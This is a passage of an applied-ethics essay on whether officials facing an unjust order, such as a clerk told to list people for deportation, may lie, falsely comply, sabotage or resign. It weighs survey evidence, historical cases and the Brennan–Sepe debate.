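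Physicians were more willing to deceive the insurer when the appeal was longer (*P* = 0.01), when it was less likely to succeed (*P* = 0.02) and when the condition was more severe (*P* < 0.001). Each *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor made no difference. Deception increased only slightly as appeals became more cumbersome, but the increase was particularly noticeable among physicians asked about severe angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart), who shifted from appealing to misrepresenting.

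Later research by Werner's group found a similar pattern. Robeznieks (2005), in *Would you fib for your patient?*, reports that 6% of physicians would misrepresent symptoms if there was enough time to appeal, and 13% if there wasn't. Among the public, 12% of those who thought physicians had enough time supported misrepresentation, compared with 50% of those who thought physicians didn't. *Support for physician deception of insurance companies* (2003) reports that 26% of 700 prospective jurors in Philadelphia, given the choice, said the physician should misrepresent the patient's condition.

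Most doctors say they would object openly, but more of them turn to deception as objecting becomes slower or less likely to succeed. We would expect this pattern if they were following something like the comparative reading. It also suggests that making appeals quicker and fairer could reduce deception.

But the experiment measured what doctors said they would do in imagined cases, and real deception may have other motives. Geist (2003), in *When and Why Physicians Deceive*, interviewed 24 physicians in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Almost all admitted deceiving insurers, some at least once a week. Many wanted to save patients money, but some also wanted to be paid more themselves. One gynaecologist lied by ticking a box saying that a patient had had multiple sexual partners, so that the insurer would cover a screening test, and explained that nobody would check. The lie was one of convenience,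 and nothing suggests that the gynaecologist had tried to persuade the insurer first.

Even if every doctor lied only when an appeal looked hopeless, this would not show that they were right to lie, because they might be wrong about the appeal. A spokeswoman for the insurance industry told Robeznieks that insurers most often withhold approval because they don't have enough information. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but if she was right, a fuller letter would often have been enough. She also pointed out that other policyholders generally pay for treatment that doctors obtain by deception. A doctor who considers only the patient and the insurer overlooks these policyholders.

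The length of an appeal can also matter because of the doctor's workload or the danger to the patient. If a patient is stable and the appeal would succeed, the doctor can't justify lying just because the paperwork is tedious. The case is harder if the paperwork takes time from other patients. If a patient with severe angina may have a heart attack before the insurer replies, a successful appeal could come too late to help, so the doctor can't count appealing as a less harmful way to protect the patient. Doctors in Werner's experiment may have given the same questionnaire answer for different reasons, some because of the danger to the patient and others because of their own workload.

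## Whether resigning is enough, or must come first

A registry clerk who has given up on objecting but doesn't want to lie can resign. Resigning deceives and injures nobody, and it keeps the clerk from taking part in the deportations. Many people would say that the clerk has then done enough and owes the 20 people nothing more. Others would add that a clerk who was free to leave should not have stayed to hand in a false list, because the chance to leave made the lie unnecessary.

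### Retreating when someone else is the target

*Retreating from Necessity* explains that philosophers usually think necessity forbids a defender to stand her ground when she could safely retreat. Retreating protects her from the same injury with less violence. Resigning looks like a similarly mild way to escape an unjust order.

But retreat works only because the attacker is after the person who leaves. The deportation order targets the 20, who stay on the list if the clerk resigns. Similarly, a bodyguard who flees when an assassin arrives keeps himself safe, but fleeing is not a milder way to protect his client, because it doesn't protect the client at all.

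On the figures used so far, resigning saves one person in expectation, open refusal saves four, and the false list saves 14. Under Lazar's comparison, the option of resigning rules out the lie only if the lie is worse than 13 wrongful deportations, while the option of open refusal already rules it out if it is worse than ten. The option of resigning therefore never decides whether the lie is allowed, because any lie it would rule out is already ruled out by the option of refusing.

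*Retreating from Necessity* also raises a puzzle. If a defender acts wrongly by fighting when she could have run, her attacker might seem entitled to use force against her in self-defence. By the same logic, if the clerk should have resigned, the ministry might be entitled to treat the false list as an attack on itself. Both conclusions are hard to accept, because the attacker can protect himself by calling off his attack, and the ministry can withdraw its order.

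Retreat is a better model when the main thing at stake is the official's own honesty. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021), Hall Hall describes leaving the British diplomatic service after 33 years. Her job at the embassy in Washington was to explain Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union, to Americans, and she believed the government wanted her to tell "half-truths". Nobody's liberty depended on her staying, and by leaving she avoided telling half-truths. She would have struggled to justify staying to undermine the policy in secret.

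Eric Rubin, an American ambassador, said in an interview that it is undemocratic for serving officials to oppose government policy in public, and that those who want to do so must resign. An official who secretly blocks a policy also overrides elected ministers, and gives them no chance to answer. This is a good reason to resign before deceiving anyone if voters could reasonably want the policy, but a weak one if the policy is to deport people who have a right to stay.

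### What a resignation leaves undone

Hannah Arendt made the sternest argument for resigning, which Luban (2021) sets out and then disputes in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*. She held that in politics obedience is support, whatever the obedient person privately thinks. Officials who disliked the Nazis but stayed in their jobs did the regime's work and made it look normal. She didn't expect them to become martyrs, since they could simply have gone home, and she thought the regime would have collapsed if they all had.

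The clerk who resigns stops supporting the ministry in both ways, which ends the clerk's part in the wrong, but the clerk still knows whose names are on the list. Anyone who knows that people are in danger and can warn them has a reason to do so, including someone who has never worked for the ministry. Resigning doesn't cancel this ordinary duty to help, and a former clerk could still telephone the 20 people or take the order to a lawyer.

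Carne Ross regretted leaving his post without speaking out. He was Britain's Iraq expert at the UN Security Council until 2002 and thought the government was exaggerating the case for war. He stopped working on Iraq a few months before the invasion, so he had no part in the final push, but he said nothing publicly. He drafted several resignation letters but sent none until 2004, after giving evidence to an official inquiry. He told Hall Hall that he had been a coward and wished he had spoken up at the time. Speaking up might have achieved nothing, and the risk was real. When he did resign, the Foreign Office warned that it would prosecute him if he talked publicly about his work.

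In *Flight as Fight*, Kirkpatrick (2014) counts leaving as a form of resistance if the person gives public reasons for going, stays attached to the group and keeps trying to change it, or helps to found an alternative that sets an example.

Her main case of the first is Robin Cook, who resigned from the British cabinet in 2003 over the Iraq war. He explained his decision in a letter, a celebrated speech to the House of Commons, many interviews and a book. Cabinet ministers may not publicly oppose the cabinet's decisions, so Cook had to leave before he could speak, whereas Hirschman tended to treat exit and voice as alternatives. It helped that Cook kept his seat in Parliament. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck argued that American officials, who have no such seat to return to, usually say nothing publicly when they leave, even if they resign because they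 disagree.

Kirkpatrick's example of the second sign is Jan Kavan, a Czech exile who smuggled books to the opposition in communist Czechoslovakia and its writings out, including Havel's essay about the greengrocer. Kavan kept working in secret after he left, so leaving doesn't always mean giving up concealment. Her example of the third is Hopedale, a Christian community in nineteenth-century Massachusetts that renounced any part in government and sheltered people escaping from slavery.

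A clerk who resigns silently shows none of these signs. Kirkpatrick accepts that her test leaves out people who keep quiet from fear or who resist covertly. Still, she is right that the public learns almost nothing from a silent resignation, which the ministry can attribute to ill health.

### Resigning alone and resigning together

Rubin thinks resignations rarely change policy. He told Hall Hall that someone who resigns in protest may be in the news for a few days, but that those who resigned over Iraq did nothing to slow the invasion.

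One resignation does little when others can draw up the list. Suppose four colleagues could do so in the clerk's place, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is one in 16, or about 6%. If the clerk first persuades them to resign together, and each then has a 90% chance of holding firm, the chance that nobody prepares the list rises to about 66%, which saves 13 people in expectation. The false list saves only one more, so the clerk would need to think the lie very minor to prefer it. But to organise the group, the clerk has to confide in four people, any of whom might report the plan, and the ministry may be able to bring in someone from another office.

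Clark (2021) found in *Should We Stay or Should We Go* that more than 100 US federal officials resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first administration, many of them jointly. After Trump blamed "both sides" for violence at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, all 17 members of a presidential committee on the arts resigned together. But only 55 of the officials Clark counted had full-time government jobs. Most of the others sat on advisory boards, and giving up such a seat is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career and hinders the government less.

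Clark thinks most of these officials wanted to distance themselves from policies they had no part in carrying out. Ted Osius, the ambassador to Vietnam, was in a position closer to the clerk's. The administration wanted him to press Vietnam to accept more than 8,000 deportees, most of them war refugees who had been loyal to the defeated South. He feared that many would suffer human rights abuses, and resigned. Resigning kept him out of the deportations, but the administration could still send someone else to make the request.

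Threats to resign have sometimes achieved more than resignations. In 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign if President George W. Bush renewed a surveillance programme they had concluded was illegal, and he changed it. In January 2021 another group of the department's leaders made a similar threat, and Trump dropped a plan to fire the acting attorney general and use the department to overturn the election he had lost. Clark concludes that when enough prominent officials threaten to resign together, they can make resistance possible where it was not before.

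Two successes don't show how often this works, since threats that fail may never become public. Both groups also consisted of senior people whose departure would have caused a scandal, while five clerks could leave a registry without any press coverage. The threats worked because the officials were still in their posts, so these cases support threatening to leave as a form of voice more than they support leaving.

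In February 2025, prosecutors in the United States objected to an order, refused to carry it out and resigned in quick succession. The Justice Department had told federal prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams, partly because, it said, the case was keeping him from helping with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the office, wrote to the attorney general explaining why she could not do it, asked for a meeting, and offered to resign if the department would not reconsider. The department accepted her resignation the next day and passed the case to prosecutors in Washington, several of whom also resigned. After seven people had resigned, a veteran prosecutor agreed to sign the request, reportedly to save his colleagues' jobs.

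The resignations therefore did not stop the department from asking the court to drop the case. But the prosecutors' letters put their reasons before the public and the judge. In April the judge dismissed the charges permanently. He refused the department's request to keep the option of reviving them, which it could have used to pressure Adams.

These prosecutors had little need for deception. A judge had to approve the dismissal in open court, so they could make their case openly to someone who could act on it, and nobody's safety depended on keeping a secret. No judge will review the order given to the registry clerk unless someone takes it to court.

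A resignation can also make way for someone more willing to comply. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, left under pressure after resisting demands to charge critics of the president. Leaving kept him out of the prosecution of one of those critics, the former FBI director James Comey, but did not prevent it. His replacement obtained an indictment within a week. A judge threw the case out in November because the replacement's appointment was unlawful.

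### Two lawyers who stayed

Luban tests Arendt's advice against the careers of two lawyers who worked for the Nazi government and later had some claim to have saved lives.

Bernhard Lösener was a Nazi by conviction who became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews in 1933. Two years later he helped write the Nuremberg Laws, which deprived Jews of citizenship. He fought party radicals who wanted to count anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent as a Jew, and got the main definition limited to people with at least three Jewish grandparents. He later claimed to have saved 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages by persuading Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, not to deport them. When he heard in 1941 that Germans were massacring deported Jews near Riga, he asked for a transfer, but he stayed in his post until it came through in 1943.

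Count Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start. He joined military intelligence in 1939 as an adviser on international law and used the post to argue against war crimes. In one dispute over economic warfare, 25 officials were against him, but he took the matter to his chief and won with his backing two days later. In 1941 he stopped a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed. He often lost, and he failed to stop Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos. The regime arrested him in 1944 and executed him in 1945.

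Luban began the study inclined to agree with Arendt and came to think she was wrong. Both men prevented harm they could not have prevented from outside, and Luban finds no sign that either man's resignation would have inspired others to leave. He thinks staying can be right, but only for officials who keep resisting and have some room to do so, which usually means having allies. Without that room, they are taking part in an evil they can't reduce and should resign.

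The evidence is much better for Moltke than for Lösener. Only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them by hiding, so Lösener's figures are probably too high. Luban adds that Himmler may have had his own reasons for sparing people, and that Lösener never explains what he did at the ministry between his occasional battles over definitions.

Luban also says that neither man's moral judgement decayed in office. That is hard to accept about Lösener, who drafted a proposal to sterilise people of part-Jewish descent and defended it as a desperate attempt to keep them alive. That may be true, but it isn't clear how he, or anyone watching him, could have distinguished such a compromise from the corruption Arendt warned about.

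Neither career clearly supports staying in order to deceive. Moltke hid a great deal, including the circle of opponents he gathered to plan for Germany after Hitler, but he succeeded at work mostly by objecting openly and going over people's heads. Lösener's case is closer to the clerk's. He argued only from expediency because he thought an appeal to humanity would finish him, and he wrote that his position condemned him to constant hypocrisy.

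Their outward loyalty also misled people other than their superiors. Friedrich Reck, a conservative diarist who loathed Hitler, believed Moltke and his class had provided cover for the regime's crimes and were now turning against it to save themselves. If an enemy of the Nazis could misjudge Moltke so badly, other Germans may well have taken his service as a reason to trust the government. This effect is part of the harm of staying and deceiving, and it would be much larger for a man with a famous name than for an unknown clerk.

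### When limiting the harm becomes part of the work

Erica Newland, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, stayed on under Trump because she hoped to push back from within. As Clark recounts, her job was to make Trump's executive orders lawful, and she tried to narrow them so they did less damage. She left about two years into his presidency and came to believe that she and her colleagues should have withheld their services altogether. The department's lawyers had narrowed his ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, which made it easier for courts to accept, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version.

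The clerk could make the same mistake by removing two names that are on the list in error. That would save two people but leave the ministry with a list of 18 that is harder to challenge in court. Handing in the false list avoids this problem because it doesn't improve the policy. But to stay trusted enough to hand in a false list, the clerk may have to hand in accurate ones too.

Suppose the ministry sends four orders, each naming 20 people, and the clerk dares to falsify only one list. The clerk saves 14 people in expectation and helps to deport 60. Staying protects more people than leaving if a competent successor would list all 80 correctly, but not if an inexperienced one would make mistakes that let more than 14 escape. People who say that someone worse would replace them usually mean someone crueller, but they should also ask whether the replacement would be less competent.

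Even if the successor would list everyone correctly, the clerk has still prepared three accurate lists. Luban similarly argues that Lösener's clauses narrowing the laws don't cancel his part in the rest of them. Luban also questions Lösener's assumption that a party zealot would have replaced him, since the superior who would have chosen the successor was partly on Lösener's side. An official can sometimes check such an assumption by looking at whom the ministry appointed to the last few vacancies.

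James Thomson, who left the US government in protest over Vietnam, described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials who stay in government keep quiet about one issue to remain influential for a more important one, then keep quiet again when that one arrives. Matthew Waxman, who advised the Pentagon on its treatment of detainees in 2004 and 2005, by contrast advised Hall Hall that people can resign only once and should choose the moment carefully. He thought the policy was wrong but stayed because the government was still arguing about it. Congress passed minimum standards for treating detainees in 2005, and the Supreme Court applied part of the Geneva Conventions to them in 2006.

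Nobody can say how much of this was Waxman's doing, and Hall Hall admits that the people she interviewed may have improved their stories in hindsight. But Waxman did keep objecting, including to the defence secretary's face, which separates him from the officials Thomson described. A clerk who stays should be able to name people who are safe as a result, and one who can name nobody after a year is just working for the ministry.

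### Those who cannot leave, and leaving afterwards

A rule that people must leave before they deceive anyone would be useless to those who can't leave. Conscripts and prisoners on a work detail can't resign. Some governments also stop their critics from leaving the country. Kirkpatrick notes that for many years China sharply restricted exit for campaigners for democracy and human rights, because it feared they would publicise its abuses abroad.

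Other people could not resign without ruining themselves. Luban's earlier advice, which Clark quotes, was that officials should quit a lawless government if they realistically can without being ruined. Someone whose wages feed a family has a stronger reason to stay than Lösener, who risked only unemployment. This reason excuses staying in the job, but not doing everything the job requires. The need for wages can't justify drawing up an accurate list of people to deport. Someone who can neither leave nor safely refuse has a better excuse for deceiving than someone who can do both.

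Even a clerk who is free to resign loses the chance to submit a false list by resigning first, because someone else will then prepare the list. The clerk can instead hand in the false list, wait until the 20 are across the border, and resign before the next order arrives. This keeps the 70% chance of saving them and spares the clerk from preparing accurate lists to stay above suspicion. But resigning the morning after handing in the list would give the ministry a reason to check it, so the clerk may have to work on for a few weeks. If an order for another 20 people comes in during that time, the clerk will have to decide all over again.

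## Where false compliance and sabotage stand

False compliance and secret sabotage nearly always damage an operation and deceive the people who run it, so their gravity depends on both. For example, a clerk who hands in a false deportation list and stays in the job for a few weeks has to keep up the deception by looking loyal every day, answering questions about the list, and acting puzzled when the police find nobody at home. The false list also makes the deportations fail, just as disabling the ministry's vans would.

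### Officials who work against their superiors

Rosemary O'Leary, an American scholar of public administration, calls this kind of resistance *guerrilla government*. The term covers anything public servants do against the stated or implied wishes of their superiors, and most of it happens in secret. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) sorts the hidden methods O'Leary collected into four types: quietly failing to carry out a policy, persuading colleagues not to carry it out, undermining it inside the agency, and passing information to outsiders who might stop it.

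Some of these methods need no lie. An official who notices a superior's mistake and lets it stand only conceals knowledge of it. But one who obeys in public and disobeys in private deceives superiors for as long as the disobedience lasts.

Two of O'Leary's cases differ in how easily others could have stopped the officials if they had been wrong. Under President Ronald Reagan, scientists in the Seattle office of the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed on a common strategy without telling the president's appointees, and did not carry out orders they disagreed with. In Nevada, three scientists from the US Department of the Interior and one from the state's wildlife department secretly campaigned for a law to dedicate water to the state's wetlands. Their superiors testified against it, but Congress passed it and Nevada's voters approved it in a referendum.

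The Nevada scientists acted without their superiors' knowledge, but they could succeed only by persuading legislators and voters, who were free to say no. The Seattle staff decided for themselves which orders would take effect, and if they misjudged one, people outside the group would have had trouble finding out.

O'Leary found that guerrilla officials' motives range from the wish to save lives to spite, as when an official delays a permit. An applicant whose permit is late can't tell which kind of official is responsible.

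### Comparing four ways to obstruct an order

The clerk could obstruct the deportation order by lying once, by false compliance, or by sabotage, either secret or open.

| Means | Harm to third parties | Can anyone undo the damage? | Can the ministry correct a mistaken clerk? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lie: says the files are at another office | Little, unless someone there gets the blame | Usually, by telling the truth | Yes, as soon as someone checks | The clerk, if the lie comes out |
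| False compliance: hands in a false list | Colleagues may get the blame | Usually, if the register is still accurate | Only if someone notices, because the work looks finished | Often nobody |
| Secret sabotage: starts a fire that looks like an electrical fault | Strangers lose records, and an electrician may lose a job | Often not | Hardly ever, because nobody knows that anyone objected | Nobody, or the wrong person |
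| Open sabotage: burns the files and admits it | Strangers lose records | Often not | Yes, but only after the damage | The clerk |

Secret sabotage ranks worst because it can do as much damage as open sabotage while hiding who did it and why. False compliance and open sabotage are harder to rank. The false list leaves the records intact, and the ministry could replace it in an afternoon if it learned the truth. But the clerk who burns the files openly has to defend the decision, perhaps in court, and nobody else is blamed for it.

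Deception can harm colleagues as well as the institution, and the risk to colleagues is easy to overlook. According to an internal memo from the US National Security Agency, Edward Snowden asked a civilian employee to enter his password at Snowden's computer, and then captured it. The memo says the man did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything, but he still had to explain himself to the FBI. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, Snowden deceived someone who had done nothing wrong and left him under suspicion.

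If a clerk has misread an order, objecting or openly refusing lets a superior correct the mistake. Secrecy prevents that correction, so mistakes do more harm. Suppose the ministry actually wants to move the 20 people to safety because a gang has threatened them. A false list then has a 70% chance of leaving them in danger.

Count leaving one person in danger as equal to one wrongful deportation. Write *e* for the chance that the clerk is mistaken and *L* for the weight of the lie, measured in wrongful deportations. If the clerk is right, the false list saves ten more people in expectation than open refusal does. If the clerk is mistaken, it leaves 14 people in danger whom the ministry would otherwise have protected. The false list then passes against open refusal only if

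*L* ≤ 10 × (1 − *e*) − 14 × *e*.

As before, a clerk who is certain can justify a lie as bad as ten wrongful deportations. If the clerk has a 10% chance of being mistaken, the limit falls to 7.6 deportations. If that chance is above about 42%, the false list can't be justified even if the lie itself has no moral weight.

Ongoing sabotage makes this worse. If the clerk secretly corrupts the database so that every later order also fails, one misreading can harm new people each month until somebody discovers the fault.

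Officials can sometimes obstruct an order without hiding anything. *Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes people who disrupt a system by following its rules too literally. If the registry's manual says that clerks must confirm every address by post, the clerk could write to all 20 people and wait for their replies. A superior can see why the list is late and change the rule. This is milder than working slowly and blaming an invented backlog, though it probably delays the order for less time.

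### A survey of Brazilian officials

Schuster and colleagues surveyed Brazilian federal officials online between July and September 2017, asking how they would respond to a harmful policy. Michel Temer was then president, having taken office after Congress impeached his elected predecessor. A secret recording had seemed to catch him endorsing bribes, and his approval rating had fallen to 3% in some polls. The researchers chose this period to study how officials respond to leaders with little claim to serve the public.

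They asked respondents to imagine that management insisted on a policy that the respondents were convinced was against the public interest and could seriously harm society. Respondents then said how often they would react in each of six ways, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always or almost always". One question measured voice, one exit, and four sabotage. Each sabotage question specified that the official would act "in private".

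| Response | What the official would do | Would do it at least "often" |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Exit | Quit if required to implement it | 33.7% |
| Sabotage | Try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Sabotage | Try to inform outside groups or the media about the harm | 30.4% |
| Sabotage | Try to disobey and not implement it | 25.1% |
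| Sabotage | Try to undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

Only 12.3% would often do all four kinds of sabotage. Of the respondents who would often do at least one kind, 73.7% would also often try to convince management. The survey didn't measure which they would do first, and the order matters to an official who would lose the chance to act secretly by objecting.

The researchers also measured *public service motivation*, a disposition to serve the public good, with 16 statements such as "I am willing to risk personal loss to help society". They scored voice, exit and sabotage from 0 to 4. Each extra point of motivation was associated with 0.7 points more voice (0.5 standard deviations), 0.5 points more exit (0.3 standard deviations) and 0.2 points more sabotage (0.2 standard deviations). A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. All three associations were statistically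 significant at the 1% level.

The officials who cared most about public service were more willing to object, quit or sabotage a policy, but the link was by far the weakest for sabotage. They may have considered sabotage a graver step. Fear may also have mattered, since officials who thought they could easily lose their jobs, or whose superiors supervised them closely, were less willing to sabotage a policy but no less willing to object or quit. Managers were less willing to sabotage and more willing to object and quit. Schuster and colleagues suggest that managers feel a stronger duty to political leaders. Managers may also find it easier to be heard.

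These answers describe intentions. An official who ticks "often" may do nothing when a real order arrives, and another may resist unexpectedly. The researchers contacted 26,616 officials, but only 15% responded, and about 1,700 answered all the questions on motivation and sabotage. Some may have wanted to look brave or public-spirited. The associations the study found also don't show that motivation causes resistance.

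Survey respondents had to assume they were convinced the policy was harmful, so their answers can't show how often officials would be right about that. The sabotage scale also combines acts that differ greatly in seriousness. Telling a journalist the truth about a policy may deceive nobody outside the agency, whereas secretly undermining the policy usually requires a long pretence.

Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) later addressed the worry that people shade their answers by running two list experiments with 557 federal treasury attorneys in Brazil under a far-right president. Respondents say *how many* items on a list apply to them, but not which, and researchers compare groups whose lists do and don't contain the sensitive item. The attorneys were widely willing to shirk if given antidemocratic orders, and less willing to commit sabotage. This makes it less likely that the similar pattern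 in the earlier survey came only from respondents protecting themselves, though the evidence is still about what people would do, not what they have done.

Brazil may also be unusual. In *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies*, Kucinskas and Silveira (2025) found that Brazilian civil servants tended to resist collectively and visibly, while American ones were often more cautious and acted alone.

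### Brennan's case for treating officials like anyone else

Surveys can't settle whether officials are entitled to obstruct their superiors in secret. Brennan's *When All Else Fails* defends many who do. Its central claim, as quoted in Reason's *Uncivil Disobedience*, is the *moral parity thesis*, which holds that officials have no more protection from defensive deception, sabotage or force than civilians do. Brennan rejects the *special immunity thesis*, which holds that such acts must meet much stricter conditions when used against officials.

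Brennan starts from the claim that we may lie to a murderer at the door or smash a kidnapper's car window. He then asks what changes if the murderer or kidnapper works for the government, and argues that every proposed answer fails.

He applies this to people inside the government too. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he says that people keep the right to defend others even if they are officials who have promised to follow orders for pay. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he imagines promising to obey a colleague in return for a salary and medical benefits. If the colleague then tells him to hack the neighbours' emails, the promise does not excuse doing so, because the neighbours never gave up their rights.

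Brennan concludes that police officers should refuse to enforce unjust laws. "Better yet," he adds, "they should lie and say yes" and then not enforce them. This ranking reverses the usual preference for open refusal.

An officer who refuses openly may lose the job to someone who will make the arrests, so pretending to agree may well protect more people. But Brennan also accepts that defensive violence is justified only when it is necessary. If the same condition applies to deception, lying is better only when open refusal would protect people less well. An officer would not need to lie, for example, if the chief would drop the policy after a few refusals.

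He also thinks people may join the army or a government bureaucracy to sabotage some of its operations. The parity thesis makes this view more plausible. If a gang is planning murders, someone may surely join it to ruin its plans, even though this means deceiving its members for months.

Joining an institution to obstruct it fits uneasily with the rest of Brennan's theory. He defends acts that stop an *immediate* injustice and says he is not offering a way to change policy. A clerk with a deportation order on the desk faces an immediate injustice, but someone who applies for the clerk's job because the ministry might issue such an order next year does not. The applicant also has to deceive colleagues who may be doing harmless work, such as processing pensions, before knowing whether there will be any injustice to prevent. Joining is easier to defend when the ministry already issues such orders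 every week and the applicant means to obstruct only those.

Brennan warns that deception and sabotage are risky and that people make mistakes. He thinks it is often best to put up with wrongs that don't threaten anyone with prison, physical harm or death.

### Legitimacy and coordination

Sepe accepts Brennan's conclusion for brutal dictatorships but not for democracies. He argues that people disagree deeply about justice but can often agree on fair procedures for making decisions. A government that follows those procedures lets them coordinate. If everyone acts on their own view of justice instead, they will constantly get in each other's way.

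In his example, an officer uses force on someone, and a bystander who thinks this is unjust attacks the officer. A second bystander thinks the first is the aggressor and attacks him. Each bystander is trying to defend an innocent person, and the result may be a disaster.

Something similar could happen in the registry without any violence. One clerk secretly removes 20 names from a list. A second clerk notices they are missing, suspects a bribe, and secretly puts them back. Neither knows the other's reasons. If the first clerk had refused openly, the two could at least have argued about it.

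Sepe adds that if the public came to accept secret obstruction for the sake of justice, people with bad motives could pretend to have good ones. An official who had taken a bribe to lose a file, for example, could claim a principled reason. He also thinks that a general permission for politicians to lie to prevent injustice would make political statements worthless, because voters would expect lies even from good politicians.

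Brennan replies in *Simone Sepe on When All Else Fails* that even if Sepe's theories show that a government has the authority to collect taxes and set speed limits, they don't show that it has the authority to commit severe injustices. Brennan thinks that someone in the 1850s could rightly have shot an officer to free a captured fugitive from slavery, even if the US government was legitimate overall. He also imagines a referendum in which every American voter but one chooses to destroy the island nation of Tuvalu with nuclear weapons for no good reason, and he thinks the dissenter has no duty to let it happen.

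Brennan is right about authority. A fair election can't give a ministry the right to deport people who are entitled to stay, so the clerk has no duty to help. But this answers only part of Sepe's objection. Brennan stipulates that the Tuvalu voter *knows* there is no good reason for the attack. Sepe worries about people who are confident but wrong, and about what happens when many of them act in secret.

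Elsewhere Brennan replies that people err far more often by obeying unjust orders than by resisting just ones. That may be true of people in general, but it is less reassuring about those who would take a government job intending to obstruct it, since they are not typical.

Sepe's worry about lies depends on how wide the permission is. If officials may lie whenever they think a policy unjust, their superiors will have to check everything. If they may lie only to prevent grave and obvious wrongs, most reports will remain trustworthy, though a mistaken or corrupt official can still claim the exception. Open refusal limits this abuse because others can see who is refusing and examine the reason.

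### Deceiving an elected government

The parity thesis allows that deceiving a minister could be worse than deceiving a murderer. The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that the thesis is close to a tautology. If some feature of governments makes it wrong to resist them, it would also be wrong to resist a private person who had that feature, so the thesis still holds. Brennan can therefore accept that lying to an elected government does extra harm, as long as a lie to a private body that did the same harm would be equally serious.

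Such a harm does seem to exist, and it falls mainly on voters, who judge a government partly by the results of its policies. If clerks quietly frustrate the deportations, voters may not hear of broken families or court cases, and may re-elect the minister believing the policy is harmless. A clerk who refuses openly may instead tell voters something they need to know. The murderer at the door is not accountable to voters, so lying to him misleads nobody else about what he is doing.

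In 2018 a senior official wrote anonymously in The New York Times that people inside Donald Trump's administration were working to thwart his "more misguided impulses". The author was later revealed to be Miles Taylor, an appointee at the Department of Homeland Security. The Conversation's *Why the anonymous op-ed sets a dangerous precedent* objects that voters had elected Trump and not the official, and contrasts the official with Martin Luther King, who broke the law openly and accepted jail. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum thinks officials may depart from their role to avoid complicity in serious injustice. The article replies that this defence works only if disobedience leads to more justice, and that the op-ed may have made the president more suspicious and later resistance harder.

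Lawfare takes the stricter view that officials facing an unlawful or unethical order must either serve faithfully or resign. This leaves out open refusal, which American law recognises. According to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders*, federal employees may refuse an order that breaks the law, and arguably must, but may not disobey just because they disagree with a policy.

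The legal scholar Jennifer Nou would sometimes allow an official to openly disobey even a lawful order, if it is morally repugnant enough. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, she requires that superiors have stopped listening to their staff and that the official has tried every internal remedy that isn't futile. The order must clearly violate a value such as legality or scientific integrity. The official must also keep to professional norms and matters of expertise, and accept the legal consequences.

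A secret resister could meet several of these conditions, but can't accept the consequences while hiding. Nou's main reason for allowing disobedience also supports openness. She sees disobedience as a way to repair a system in which staff can no longer get information to the top, and a clerk who hands in a false list gives the minister worse information than before.

These are good reasons to count secret obstruction as worse than open refusal, especially under an elected government. Elections and courts also affect how confident the clerk should be. Suppose the clerk sees a 5% chance of being mistaken, then learns that an independent court has examined the order and upheld it, and raises that estimate to 30%. With the figures used above, the worst lie the clerk could justify falls from one as bad as 8.8 wrongful deportations to one as bad as 2.8, before counting any harm to voters.

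The clerk may still be justified, because the order names 20 people, the wrong to them may be irreversible, and the false list obstructs nothing else. Taylor's colleagues were resisting a president's impulses in general, which made it much harder to say whom they were protecting or when they should stop. The Appeal's *If Border Patrol agents should refuse to tear gas children* reports that Delmas defends "covert foot dragging" as a way for officials to limit damage from within. That defence is more convincing for a particular order with identifiable victims than for a whole programme that voters chose.

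An elected government can lose its protection from this argument if it jails its critics, ignores the courts and closes the newspapers that would have reported the deportations. Voters may then never hear of an open refusal. Deceiving the ministry deprives them of much less in that case, because the government has already kept them from learning what it does.
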